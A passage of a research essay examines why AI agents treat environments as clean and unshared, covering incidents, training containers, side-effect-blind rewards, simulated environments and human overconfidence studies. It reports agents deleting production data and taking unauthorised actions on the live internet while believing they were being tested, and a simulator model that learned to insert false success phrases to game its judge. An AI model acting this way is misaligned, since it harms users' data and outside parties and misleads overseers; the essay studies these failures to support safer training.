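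This default is harder to check than the one at PocketOS. The PocketOS agent could have looked up where a volume belonged, but no single command can show whether a whole environment is real, because a good simulation returns the same output as a real system. An agent can only look for things that a simulation would be unlikely to include, such as the unrelated cloud account.

An agent that suspects it is in a test may be more careful because it thinks someone is assessing its conduct, or less careful because it thinks nothing it touches is real. The second effect is dangerous when the suspicion is wrong, and it fits what happened in at least the Mythos 5 run.

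These incidents don't show how often agents make this mistake in ordinary work, where users rarely tell them that everything is simulated. Harmful behaviour may also occur without the false statement about internet access. Anthropic reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. It is unclear from Anthropic's summary whether the model thought its targets were real.

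### Revising an assumption and revising a premise

An agent should be able to drop an assumption it made itself easily once it sees contrary evidence. At PocketOS, one line identifying the volume as part of production would have been enough. Getting the agent to look for that line is harder, because it may not notice that it has assumed anything.

A premise given to the agent is one of its hard facts. If an observation contradicts it, the agent's facts are inconsistent, and default logic doesn't determine which one to drop. The agent has to judge whether the prompt's author was mistaken or the observation is misleading. Trusting the prompt is usually sensible, since its author normally knows more about the environment. But the agent still has to allow for the author being wrong, particularly when a mistake would harm people outside the exercise. If the agent gives up the premise, it also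 has to reconsider whatever depended on it, which Opus 4.7 failed to do with its permission to attack.

False premises can also come from a project's configuration. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), software engineer Bruno Lemos asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. The agent reportedly ran the project's tests and then a cleanup that emptied the production database's users table, because the project's address for its test database pointed to the production one. The configuration identified the database as a test database, so the agent didn't have to guess, but counting the users before the cleanup might still have exposed the error.

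After its three incidents, Anthropic advised evaluators to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, an agent that trusts the claim will conclude that whatever it reaches can't be the internet. The instruction would still apply and give the agent a reason to stop, but only if the agent recognises that it has reached the internet. Mythos 5 had convinced itself that it hadn't.

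## How training teaches models to expect clean, typical environments

Unlike the models in Anthropic's evaluations, the PocketOS agent was not told that it was working in a simulation, but it still assumed that a live volume belonged to staging. Such an expectation presumably comes from training, which has two broad stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then adapts it to its job. For agents, much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

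Training text, practice environments and scoring could each lead a model to expect disposable files and no other users. How much each contributes is mostly conjecture, but there is good evidence about how developers build the environments and what the scores don't measure.

### What writers leave out

People tend to write about what is worth mentioning, so how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme called this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In the text they counted, "murdered" was far more common than "blinked". The green bananas example mentioned earlier probably shows the same effect in a language model.

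Text about computers probably has similar gaps. Someone who posts a terminal session on a forum rarely mentions that the directory is their own or that nobody else logs in to the machine. Tutorials often start from a fresh installation so that every reader gets the same result. Step nine of a tutorial can safely delete the `build` directory if step four created it. A model trained on many such pages is exposed to delete commands with no check before them, and the fact that made the check unnecessary is several steps back or missing.

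But reporting bias can also make a model too cautious. People write long post-mortems about lost production databases and nothing about thousands of uneventful deletions, so a model that took its frequencies straight from such stories would overestimate how often deletions go wrong. Which tendency is stronger may depend on whether the agent's context looks more like a tutorial or a post-mortem. A routine disk clean-up looks more like a tutorial, at least until something goes wrong. This is a guess, and no one seems to have traced an agent's assumptions about unseen files back to either kind of text.

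### Containers built for one task

The practice environments are easier to examine because their builders describe them. *CodeMidas* (2026) presents a system that makes training tasks out of existing software by deleting part of a program and asking an agent to write it again. Each task runs in a container, an isolated and disposable system on a larger machine. The preparation goes roughly like this:

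1. Every task starts from the same base container image. An agent installs the packages the project needs.
2. A clean-up removes anything that might reveal the deleted code, including compiled files, cached copies and files left by the agents that built the task. It also removes the original tests for that part of the program.
3. The system checks the task in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in the two that hold the incomplete program and pass in the four that hold the reference solution.
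4. Before training begins, a further filter searches what the agent will be able to see for leftovers it could exploit.

Other training suites also remove the project's history. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes deleting links to outside copies of the repository, all branches except the current one, and the records an agent could use to recover old versions. *LEGO-RL* (2026) collapses the history into a single commit (a saved version) while the agent works. The purpose is to prevent cheating. Before this defence, agents read the history, where the real fix may be stored, in 4.6 to 20.5 percent of runs.

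These precautions are sensible, but in an ordinary project the Git history and other branches also show what colleagues have been working on. An agent that checks who last changed a file in a *LEGO-RL* container will find a single commit and no work in progress. After thousands of such tasks, a model could reasonably learn that these checks aren't worth making.

Training containers hold real projects with their packages and supporting files, so a model is unlikely to learn from them to expect empty directories. But usually nobody else is using the container. No colleague copies in a file partway through the task, no billing job reads the files that night, and the developers delete the container afterwards. Assuming that nobody else needs the files is a good default in such a container because it is nearly always true there.

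Tests of agents often use similar environments. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) runs each agent in a disposable container under an account with limited permissions. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing safety benchmarks for simplified environments such as "minimal working directories". An agent that wrongly assumes by default that its environment is clean and typical could therefore pass many tests before anyone noticed. These sources describe what developers build, so they do not establish what models learn from it or whether models carry the assumption over to real servers.

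### Rewards that ignore side effects

A correct run makes the requested change and leaves everything else alone. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) calls these requirements the postcondition and the frame condition, the latter named after the frame problem. He tested whether two benchmarks check both conditions: AppWorld, which simulates personal apps, and WorkArena, which has agents fill in forms in business software. Developers use both benchmarks for reinforcement learning as well as testing.

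Abrich introduced one deliberate fault into each of a set of correct runs, then graded them with the benchmark's own checking program. The programs reliably caught missing and wrong work. AppWorld's program rejected all 168 faulty runs, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. The faults in the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already had the right value.

Runs with unrequested changes passed the tests much more often. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to ask coworkers for their share of a dinner bill, and a run that sent one coworker the request twice passed. Repeating the last action added extra data in 5 of the 16 types of task, and the tests accepted the repeat in 2 of those 5. When WorkArena checked a form only after submission, it passed all 36 runs that had filled in a field nobody asked for. Checking after every field caught some of these changes, but it still passed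 all eight runs in which the extra field was a text or reference field filled last.

Abrich wrote the faults after reading the checking programs, so these numbers aren't an estimate of how often such programs miss agents' side effects. The programs did check for some side effects. AppWorld's tests for the dinner task, for example, check that the agent hasn't edited or deleted existing requests.

Three published training methods compute their rewards from these AppWorld tests alone, so a duplicate request would earn the maximum reward. One of them, described in *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents*, topped AppWorld's public leaderboard in February 2026. Abrich points out that such a reward neither corrects nor encourages a habit of sending duplicates.

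Rewards for coding tasks can miss even more of an agent's side effects. The training in *One to More, More to One* applies only the agent's source code changes to a fresh container and runs the tests there. This stops an agent from earning reward by tampering with the tests, but an agent could also empty an unrelated directory while making a correct fix and receive the same score.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how much scoring only the finished task can miss. On code-writing tasks, Claude Code with the older model Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to meet the objective in 1 percent of cases but made unnecessary changes to the environment, such as installing packages, in 9.8 percent. In at least 8.8 percent of cases, therefore, the agent met the objective but caused an unwanted side effect. A language model judged both the failures and the unnecessary changes from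 the logs. On file-management tasks, GPT-5 in the smolagents scaffold deleted files without being asked in 24 percent of cases.

### A small reward calculation

Suppose an agent earns 1 for clearing disk space, and each extra command costs *c* = 0.01. A fraction *p* of directories is in use by somebody else. If the agent looks first, it recognises a fraction *d* = 0.9 of those and leaves them alone, which means giving up the reward for the task. Deleting a directory in use does damage *L*. The expected values are

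$$V_{\text{skip}} = 1 - pL, \qquad V_{\text{probe}} = 1 - c - pd - p(1-d)L$$

and the advantage of looking first is

$$V_{\text{probe}} - V_{\text{skip}} = pd(L-1) - c$$

| Setting | *p* | *L* | Delete at once | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, no other users, damage ignored | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Training, no other users, damage scored | 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Training, other users, damage ignored | 0.05 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.945 |
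| Real server | 0.05 | 20 | 0.00 | 0.845 |

In all three training settings, the agent does best by deleting immediately. On the real server, that habit destroys all the value of the work on average, while running a single listing first saves most of it.

The middle rows show that penalising damage changes nothing if there is nobody in the container to harm. They also show that adding other users without penalising damage makes checking for them less worthwhile, because an agent that finds them and holds back loses its reward. A developer who wants cautious agents has to both add other users and penalise damage.

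The penalty per command, *c*, is an assumption, and many training rewards don't include one. If *c* is zero and the container has no other users, looking first doesn't change the reward. Training also rewards looking when it helps with the task, such as reading a file to fix a bug in it. The calculation therefore gives a reason to expect little checking for other people's sake, but it would be wrong to expect reinforcement learning to remove all checking.

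Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap: Autonomous Exploration for LLM Agents* (not the paper by Althoubi with the same main title), measured how rewarding task success affects exploration. They put models into three text-based worlds without a task, told them to learn as much as they could within 100 steps, and measured the share of important places, objects and possible actions that the models discovered. Ordinary task training reduced this share from 28.5 to 18.8 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2 to 12.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

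Part of the drop may occur simply because a model trained on tasks stops early when it has none. In one of the worlds, Qwen2.5-7B went from 63 steps to 7. But the models also differed when they had tasks. In failed attempts, information-seeking made up 1.0 percent of the actions of a model trained on tasks alone, compared with 7.5 percent for one also rewarded for exploring. Adding the exploration rewards also raised task success, from 73.9 to 77.2 percent for Qwen3-4B.

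Not all larger commercial models have this problem. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5 percent of what there was to discover, while GPT-4.1 found 49.3 percent. The developers of these models probably train on more than task success. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) lists following instructions precisely and matching human style among the aims of its reinforcement learning, alongside running tests until they pass.

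Newer models aren't necessarily more careful. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, quotes OpenAI's figures for destructive behaviour in internal simulations, which were 0.019 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5. OpenAI described the newer model as too eager to finish and inclined to assume that an action is allowed unless clearly prohibited, which is a closed-world reading of the rules. Rewarding models for finishing tasks could produce this assumption, but the two figures don't show the cause.

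### Planted solutions that agents saw and ignored

An agent may see useful information in its environment and still not use it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by planting a complete solution to each task in the environment. In two benchmarks, they put the solution in the agent's working directory as `solution.sh`. In AppWorld, they added a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's context and how often the agent opened, ran or called it.

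| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (varied terminal tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (bug fixes) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

The ranges cover three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. Both columns are shares of all runs. In the Terminal-Bench runs where the agent saw the file, it used the file roughly 46 to 63 percent of the time, so the gap there is smaller than it looks in the table. The gap in AppWorld is very large by either measure.

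To check whether the agents suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning that followed each unused discovery. It found no such suspicion in any run. Usually the agent didn't mention the solution, or mentioned it in passing and carried on. Inability doesn't explain the result either. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file, it did so in 95 percent of Terminal-Bench runs and solved 82 percent of the tasks, compared with 56 percent without that instruction.

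A trained aversion to shortcuts is harder to rule out, because an agent could have one without writing it down. Developers try to stop agents from copying reference solutions, and a user who asks for a bug fix may well want the agent to work it out. But an agent avoiding the file on principle would have little reason to change its mind after further thought, and gpt-oss-120b used the file more often when it reasoned for longer (11 percent of runs at the lowest setting and 37 percent at the highest). The figure rose to 53 percent when it was prompted to consider whether anything it had just seen was relevant.

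So an agent can have an unusual fact in its context and still continue as it would in a typical environment. Engländer and colleagues hypothesize that this comes from training examples in which tool output always fits the plan, so the model learns to fetch what it is looking for and not to notice anything else. They tried to correct the habit with three kinds of fine-tuning, including one that removed files and restored them in the middle of a task, but none helped.

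They also found that giving agents a dedicated editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. This happened even with a model they had fine-tuned without the tool, which they take as a sign that the behavior comes from pre-training. But Cohere had already post-trained Command A Reasoning, so the behavior could have come from that training.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current agents only vary how they sample from a fixed distribution, without updating a model of their environment. Engländer and colleagues found that more random sampling made almost no difference, which fits part of this argument. But "fixed" seems too strong, since a short reminder made the agent use an observation more often.

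The experiment applies less directly to `tmp_export`, because the agent never opened that directory and so had no observation to ignore. Ignoring a planted solution also means missing a benefit, and agents may respond differently to a warning. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that looking is enough. An agent could list `tmp_export`, see a file called `billing_input.csv` and delete it anyway. In tests with planted attacks, Feng and colleagues found that even agents that explicitly recognised a risk did not reliably avoid the harmful action.

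### Changing who else is in the environment

OpenAI has come closest to including other people in training environments. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the run. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This changes both *p* and *L* in the calculation above.

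Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that successive Codex models scored 66, 76 and then 88 percent on avoiding destructive actions. These scores don't isolate the effect of the simulated user, because OpenAI also added prompting against such actions and the models differed in other ways.

No one seems to have published a controlled experiment that varies the clutter or the other users in training environments and then measures caution. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, offer a partial template, though they vary the test conditions rather than the training. Their agents move through a grid, see only a small window of it, and must spend energy to see further or reveal hidden squares. The researchers switch on one difficulty at a time, such as unreliable observations. Most of the stronger models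 spent energy looking around early and then mainly moved, so having to use energy doesn't always deter them from looking.

An experiment could train four copies of one model on the same tasks, two in ordinary clean containers and two in containers with other accounts, scheduled jobs and programs that depend on shared files. In each pair, one copy would be scored on the task alone and the other would also lose reward for damage. Programs can do this scoring, as Feng and colleagues demonstrate with checks of logs, files and databases. A fifth copy should train in a container with extra files that nobody needs, to separate the effect of other users from the effect of clutter.

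The researchers would then test all five agents on unfamiliar servers and record how often each one checked before deleting, whether it acted on what it found, and how much damage it did. They would also have to count needless checks and refusals, because an agent could avoid doing damage by never deleting anything.

If the calculation is right, only the copy trained with both other users and a penalty for damage should become much more careful. If other users alone were enough to make a copy more careful, exposure to them would be changing what the model expects. If all the copies stayed as careless as the original model, the cause would more likely be pre-training or earlier post-training. Pre-training is hard to test directly because, as Engländer and colleagues note, a model that has only been pre-trained can't work as an agent. Researchers could instead give such a model an unfinished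 terminal session and compare the probabilities it assigns to a listing command and a deletion command coming next.

The servers would have to include situations where mistakes are likely. At the rate reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, 50,000 ordinary runs would produce only about ten destructive actions, too few to compare five models. A server with a full disk and a directory the agent hasn't opened, named something like `tmp_export`, would be a better test.

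## Language models that simulate environments and make up their hidden state

Developers can also train or test an agent without a container by using a second language model to simulate the computer. The agent issues a command, and the second model writes what a real machine might have returned, without running the command. Researchers call this second model a language world model. It usually has no machine to consult, so it has to make up any files, users and errors that aren't in its prompt.

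An early example is ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). They used it to test how agents might cause harm with tools such as terminals and bank accounts, without building a working copy of each tool. GPT-4 wrote the tools' responses, and in one version it also set up situations where the agent was likely to fail. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 percent of the failures found this way would be genuine real-world failures.

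### Why the simulator has to invent files

On a real machine, the output of a command depends on the environment state. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write this as

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state before action $a_t$, and $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent sees afterwards. A language world model produces its prediction from something else:

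$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t)$$

Here *d* is a written description of the environment and $h_t$ is the history of earlier actions and observations. The state does not appear in the second formula, because the model has only text about it.

Suppose a language world model simulates the server with the full disk:

1. The description gives the operating system, the installed programs and the size of the disk.
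2. The history contains the report that the disk is 97 percent full and the listing that includes `tmp_export`.
3. The agent's next action is `ls -a tmp_export`.
4. The model writes a listing, which goes to the agent and becomes part of the history.

The first three steps don't establish what the directory contains, but the model has to write something. A listing without files would mean that the directory is empty, which is as much a guess as a listing with three old logs. A real terminal never prints "unknown" for a directory's contents, so a simulator that imitates one can't give the open-world answer that the contents are unknown.

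A second run might produce a different answer, as in the game of twenty questions. But once the listing is in the history, later outputs have to agree with it.

Deletion causes a different difficulty, because `rm -rf tmp_export` prints nothing. In an example from Long and colleagues, a command to display a deleted `report.txt` should produce an error, but no earlier output shows that the file is gone. The model can infer the deletion because the delete command is still in the history. This would be harder if the agent had run a clean-up script without ever opening it, because the model would have to invent what the script deleted. If the agent then checks how full the disk is, the answer depends on the sizes of files that the model may never have described.

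### Keeping the state in the conversation or in a separate record

Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained two models specifically to simulate environments, using more than 10 million recorded interactions. The models cover seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers, search engines and Android phones. They keep no separate record of the environment's state. Before each output, they reason in writing about what the history implies. In one run, one model had to predict the output of a command that counts the bytes in a file. It went back to the file's contents, shown several turns earlier, and counted the characters one by one to get the right answer, 53.

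This can work when the history contains the relevant fact. Long and colleagues wanted a simulator that would also keep track of changes that no output had shown. Their system, Trace2Env, uses an ordinary language model without further training and gives it three resources. A "worldbook", compiled from recordings of the real environment, describes how commands behave. A structured record holds what is true in the current run, and a memory holds the run's earlier commands and outputs. Trace2Env would handle the deletion of `tmp_export` roughly like this:

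1. It retrieves worldbook entries about `rm` and labels how far each one applies to the current run.
2. The model consults the record and the memory, then proposes an output (nothing) and a change to the record.
3. A program tests the change on a copy of the record and saves it if it breaks no rules.
4. When the agent later lists `tmp_export`, the model can use the record and the memory to return an error.

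Long and colleagues adopt the open-world assumption for the record. They tell the model in the prompt that a file missing from the record is unknown, not nonexistent, and that it must not predict a "no such file" error from the absence alone. This complicates deletions, because one permitted change removes a file's entry and leaves the record looking as if the file had never come up. The model then has to find the delete command in the memory to tell the two cases apart. The softbot avoided this problem because it could store a fact as false.

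When neither the record nor the memory helps, the prompt requires the model to predict what "an ordinary container with the task's files would do", which is default reasoning. Trace2Env therefore treats the contents of `tmp_export` as unknown in its record but outputs typical contents. The model can note its uncertainty in a separate field, but the agent receives only the output, where an invented file looks the same as a recorded one.

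### Four kinds of simulator error

A simulator can be wrong about `tmp_export` in several ways, and they matter for different reasons.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Plausible value unlike the real one | The simulator lists three old logs, but the real directory contains billing data |
| Contradiction between turns | The agent deletes the directory, and a later listing still shows it |
| False success | The real command would fail for lack of permission, but the simulator shows it succeeding |
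| Missing hazard | A nightly job reads the real directory, but no such job exists in the simulation |

Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy with their own benchmark, AgentWorldBench. It contains 2,170 actions that agents took in real environments and the real outputs. The simulator receives the history up to each action and predicts the output. Another language model, GPT-5.2, compares the prediction with the real output and rates the prediction from 1 to 5 on each of format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The score is the average of these ratings, rescaled to 0 to 100.

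The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.71, compared with 58.25 for GPT-5.4 and 54.74 for the same base model without the simulation training. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen-AgentWorld with rewards based largely on the same five criteria, so its half-point lead over GPT-5.4 isn't strong evidence that it is the better simulator.

These scores mostly don't count the first error in the table. The instructions for judging terminal output say not to penalise different but reasonable values for anything that existed before the run, such as the listing of an existing directory. If the real `tmp_export` held billing data and the simulator listed three old logs, the prediction could still get full marks. This rule is fair because the simulator had no information about the real contents, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that it had described the real server correctly.

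Zuo and colleagues tested for false successes and contradictions separately, using programs to check the simulated output. In the error tests, the action had failed in the real environment, and the simulator had to produce a suitable error. In the consistency tests, the output depended on an earlier event, such as a change to a file. The table gives the results for terminals.

| Model | AgentWorldBench score | Error tests passed | Consistency tests passed |
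|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.69 | 88.7% | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.51 | 81.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without simulation training | 55.30 | 65.7% | 42.7% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.73 | 77.7% | 51.2% |

Simulation training clearly helped, but Qwen-AgentWorld still failed nearly half the consistency tests and more than a fifth of the error tests. GPT-5.4 has the lowest benchmark score of the four and the best result on errors. So a developer who chose a simulator by its benchmark score could end up with one that hides more failures. (Zuo and colleagues write that Qwen-AgentWorld came second overall on these programmed checks, but their own results put it fourth, behind GPT-5.4 and two Claude models.)

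Training can encourage a model to report false successes. Zuo and colleagues found that their model had learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its simulated outputs, because the judging model gave higher scores to outputs that contained them. They countered this partly by basing a tenth of the reward on programmed checks, which the phrases can't influence.

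### When a false success carries on

When a simulator wrongly reports that an action succeeded, that one error can invalidate every later step. Long and colleagues demonstrated this with ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks. They had an agent attempt 100 tasks in both the real game and a simulated one, then replayed the commands from the simulated runs in the real game to see how many still worked. They did the same with 40 tasks from SciWorld, a text game set in a science laboratory.

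| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to place two tissue boxes on a coffee table. It typed `put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1`, which the real game doesn't accept because the correct verb is `move`. The model prompted to simulate the game reported that the box was on the table. The agent then picked up another box, placed it the same way and finished the task. In the real game, the first box stayed in the agent's hands, so the later steps failed too. When Trace2Env simulated the game, it correctly replied that nothing had happened. The agent then checked what it was carrying, asked for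 help, found the right verb and completed the task.

The prompted simulation was coherent throughout, so a check for contradictions would not have revealed its error. But the 3 percent figure shouldn't be read as a typical rate. Many ALFWorld tasks end with placing an object, so one wrong belief about a verb could cause most of them to fail. Trace2Env could learn the verb from recordings of 40 successful games, which the prompted model did not have. A replay is also a harsh test, because an agent playing the real game would have seen the error and could have tried something else.

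### Hazards that never appear

None of these tests measures how often a simulator leaves out a rare hazard. AgentWorldBench compares each prediction with what happened in one real run, so a hazard counts only if it came up in that run. Even then, missing it would barely affect the score. If one action in a thousand met such a hazard, the benchmark would contain about two such actions, and getting both completely wrong would lower the average by about a tenth of a point.

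Simulators also probably learn from data that contains few hazards. Zuo and colleagues removed cycles in which an agent repeatedly produced garbled commands and errors, and they excluded some recordings in which the environment had failed. This is a sensible way to clean data, but it also removes some examples of things going wrong. Long and colleagues built most of their worldbooks only from successful runs, in which the agent probably didn't do damage such as deleting someone else's database.

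One example is the accident in which Windows junctions led a deletion script into a live project. To reproduce it, a simulator would have had to make up 614 folders that looked ordinary but led elsewhere, and then keep track of them until the script ran. A simulator asked for a typical project folder would be unlikely to include even one.

### Previewing an action

An agent could use a simulator to predict what a command would do before running it. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for shared systems that nobody can copy or reset. The agent drafts several plans, a simulator predicts the response to each action in them, and the agent chooses the most promising plan.

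The simulator can send up to six read-only queries to the live system before each prediction, so it doesn't have to guess everything. It can also run a short program to work out a result exactly, such as the text of a document after a replacement. With 16 candidate plans, the chosen plan succeeded in 67 percent of tasks on average, compared with 23 percent when the simulator had to predict from a fixed prompt. The method also beat the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model by an average of 12 percentage points. These figures measure task success on three benchmarks, so they don't directly show how often the predicted outputs were right.

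Li and colleagues also prove that choosing each query in light of the last answer can save an enormous number of queries. Suppose the relevant fact lies at the end of a chain of *D* lookups, and each lookup reveals which of *K* items to read next. A simulator that follows the chain needs at most *D* + 1 reads. One that must choose all its reads in advance needs at least

$$\left(1 - \delta - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) K^D$$

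where δ is the permitted chance of error and β is the length of the answer in bits. With three lookups, ten options at each, a 10 percent chance of error and a ten-bit answer, that is 4 reads compared with 800.

The proof assumes that each item points to the next, but nothing in `tmp_export` points to the billing job that uses it. The reference is in the job's configuration, which names the directory. A simulator that started from the directory and followed references could therefore read every file in it without finding the job. It would first have to consider that something might depend on the directory, then search the scheduled jobs for the directory's name.

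The simulator also reads the live system's current state and works out the effects of the planned actions itself. Li and colleagues treat the underlying state as fixed during this process because reading doesn't change it. On a shared server, however, another user might change the state before the agent carries out the plan.

The main difficulty with deletion would remain even if a simulator predicted command output perfectly. `rm -rf tmp_export` prints nothing whether the directory holds old logs or the only copy of the billing data, so an accurate prediction could give the agent no warning. A useful preview would have to show what the command would change, as Trace2Env's proposed changes do, and what would later happen to anything that relied on the deleted files.

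An agent can also preview an action in its own reasoning. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict outputs and then used it as an agent. The predictions it made before acting were right 78.3 percent of the time, up from 69.9 percent before the training. In one task, the untrained version repeatedly changed a mail server's routing settings because it predicted that the server would check those settings before checking whether the recipient existed. The trained version correctly predicted the opposite order and fixed the list of recipients. But more than a fifth of the trained model's predictions were still wrong, too many to justify skipping a real check before an irreversible command.

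### Testing agents for safety

Simulation allows tests that would be too dangerous to run on a real system. In a simulated bank or hospital, an agent can make a wrong transfer or delete the wrong records without harming anyone. A container running the real software also prevents most harm, but somebody has to build it, and the software may not be available to copy.

A tester can also ask for unusual conditions. One of Zuo and colleagues' prompts describes a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space and specifies that an installation must download normally and then fail while unpacking. A tester could state that `tmp_export` contains the only copy of the billing data and that a nightly job reads it. This addresses the omission that is hardest to detect, because the simulator no longer has to supply the hazard itself. The simulator may not follow the instruction, however, so the tester should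 check each run. In terminal tests, Claude Opus 4.6 followed such instructions 68.7 percent of the time and Qwen-AgentWorld 59.0 percent.

If the simulator isn't told what the environment contains, the result of a safety test may depend on what it invents. Suppose an agent deletes `tmp_export` without looking inside. The agent appears safe if the simulator later describes the contents as old logs, and reckless if it mentions missing billing data, even though the agent had the same information in both cases. Often there is no fact about what the directory contained, because the simulator never generated its contents.

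It therefore makes more sense to judge the agent by what it knew when it acted. A grader can check whether it listed the directory, looked for jobs that used it and responded properly to what it found. This works even when the files are invented. But contradictions can still undermine the test, since an agent that sees a deleted directory reappear has good reason to think the environment isn't real.

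### Producing training data

Invented details can do more lasting damage in training, because a model may learn them. Zuo and colleagues warn that an agent trained with a simulated search engine could learn plausible but false facts from its search results. To avoid this, they built 1,000 entirely fictional worlds. For each world, they first created a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, and the simulator then wrote search results that agreed with it. The agent couldn't mistake these facts for real ones or answer from memory.

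Fixing the facts in advance also gives the simulator less to make up. Zuo and colleagues found that training in simulation depends on a detailed enough starting state. They trained an agent to use software tools in a simulator that had no detailed instructions, and its score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on one benchmark and rose from 21.5 to 24.6 on another. When the simulator had instructions that specified the hidden state and introduced errors and incomplete results, the scores reached 36.1 and 33.8.

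Training in a simulator can work better than training in the real environment. Zuo and colleagues trained two copies of a search agent, one with a live search engine and one in the fictional worlds. They instructed the simulator to write search summaries that hinted at the answer without giving it, so the agent had to open the pages. The agent trained in simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to opening 4.0, while the one trained on the live engine dropped to 1.5 because real summaries often contained enough to answer the question. On a test with real searches, the simulation-trained agent scored 50.3 and the other scored 45.6.

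However, the search agent opened pages because its own task required it. To teach an agent to check who else uses `tmp_export`, a developer would still have to add other users to the simulated environment and penalise damage, as in a container. With a simulator, the developer could add those users through a written instruction to the language model.

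## Human overconfidence when information is missing

People also act on partial information as though it were complete. Psychologists have studied this for about fifty years, usually by hiding some information from one group of participants, showing it to another, and comparing the two groups' judgments. The incidents described earlier don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows what the same agent would have done if it had seen the missing fact.

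### What you see is all there is

In his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the phrase "what you see is all there is" to describe how people form judgments from the information they have without allowing for what they lack. Their confidence then depends on how coherent their story is, and it is easy to make a coherent story from very little information. Kahneman told Gallup that this is a mistake because confidence should depend on the quality and quantity of the evidence.

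Someone can be more confident because they know less. A full disk, a request to free space and a name beginning with `tmp` all suggest that `tmp_export` can be deleted. Someone who had also read the billing job's configuration would be less sure, because their evidence would be less consistent.

In Kahneman's account, a person usually doesn't ask whether anyone else uses the directory. This differs slightly from the closed-world assumption, under which the person would conclude that nobody else does.

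It also differs from availability, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, define availability as judging an event to be likely or frequent if examples of it are easy to recall or imagine. Their participants estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes, and judged homicide about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Murders are easier to recall, partly because newspapers cover them more. The two newspapers in a related study printed about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

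People who judge by availability make errors when the examples they remember are unrepresentative. People can make the mistake Kahneman describes even when their information is accurate and representative, if they forget that they don't have all of it.

### Causes missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw the full tree, while others saw it without three of the named branches. Everyone read in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities. Each student then divided 100 starting failures among the branches they could see.

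If the students with the shorter trees had allowed for what was missing, they would have put those failures under "all other problems". Let $o_{\text{full}}$ and $o_{\text{short}}$ be the average shares that the two groups gave to "all other problems", and let $h$ be the share that the full-tree group gave to the three branches hidden from the other group. The proportion of the hidden failures that ended up in the right place is

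$$\frac{o_{\text{short}} - o_{\text{full}}}{h}$$

The formula gives 100 percent if people fully account for the hidden branches and 0 percent if they ignore them. The table shows the results for the averages Slovic and colleagues report, including those from a later test with professional mechanics.

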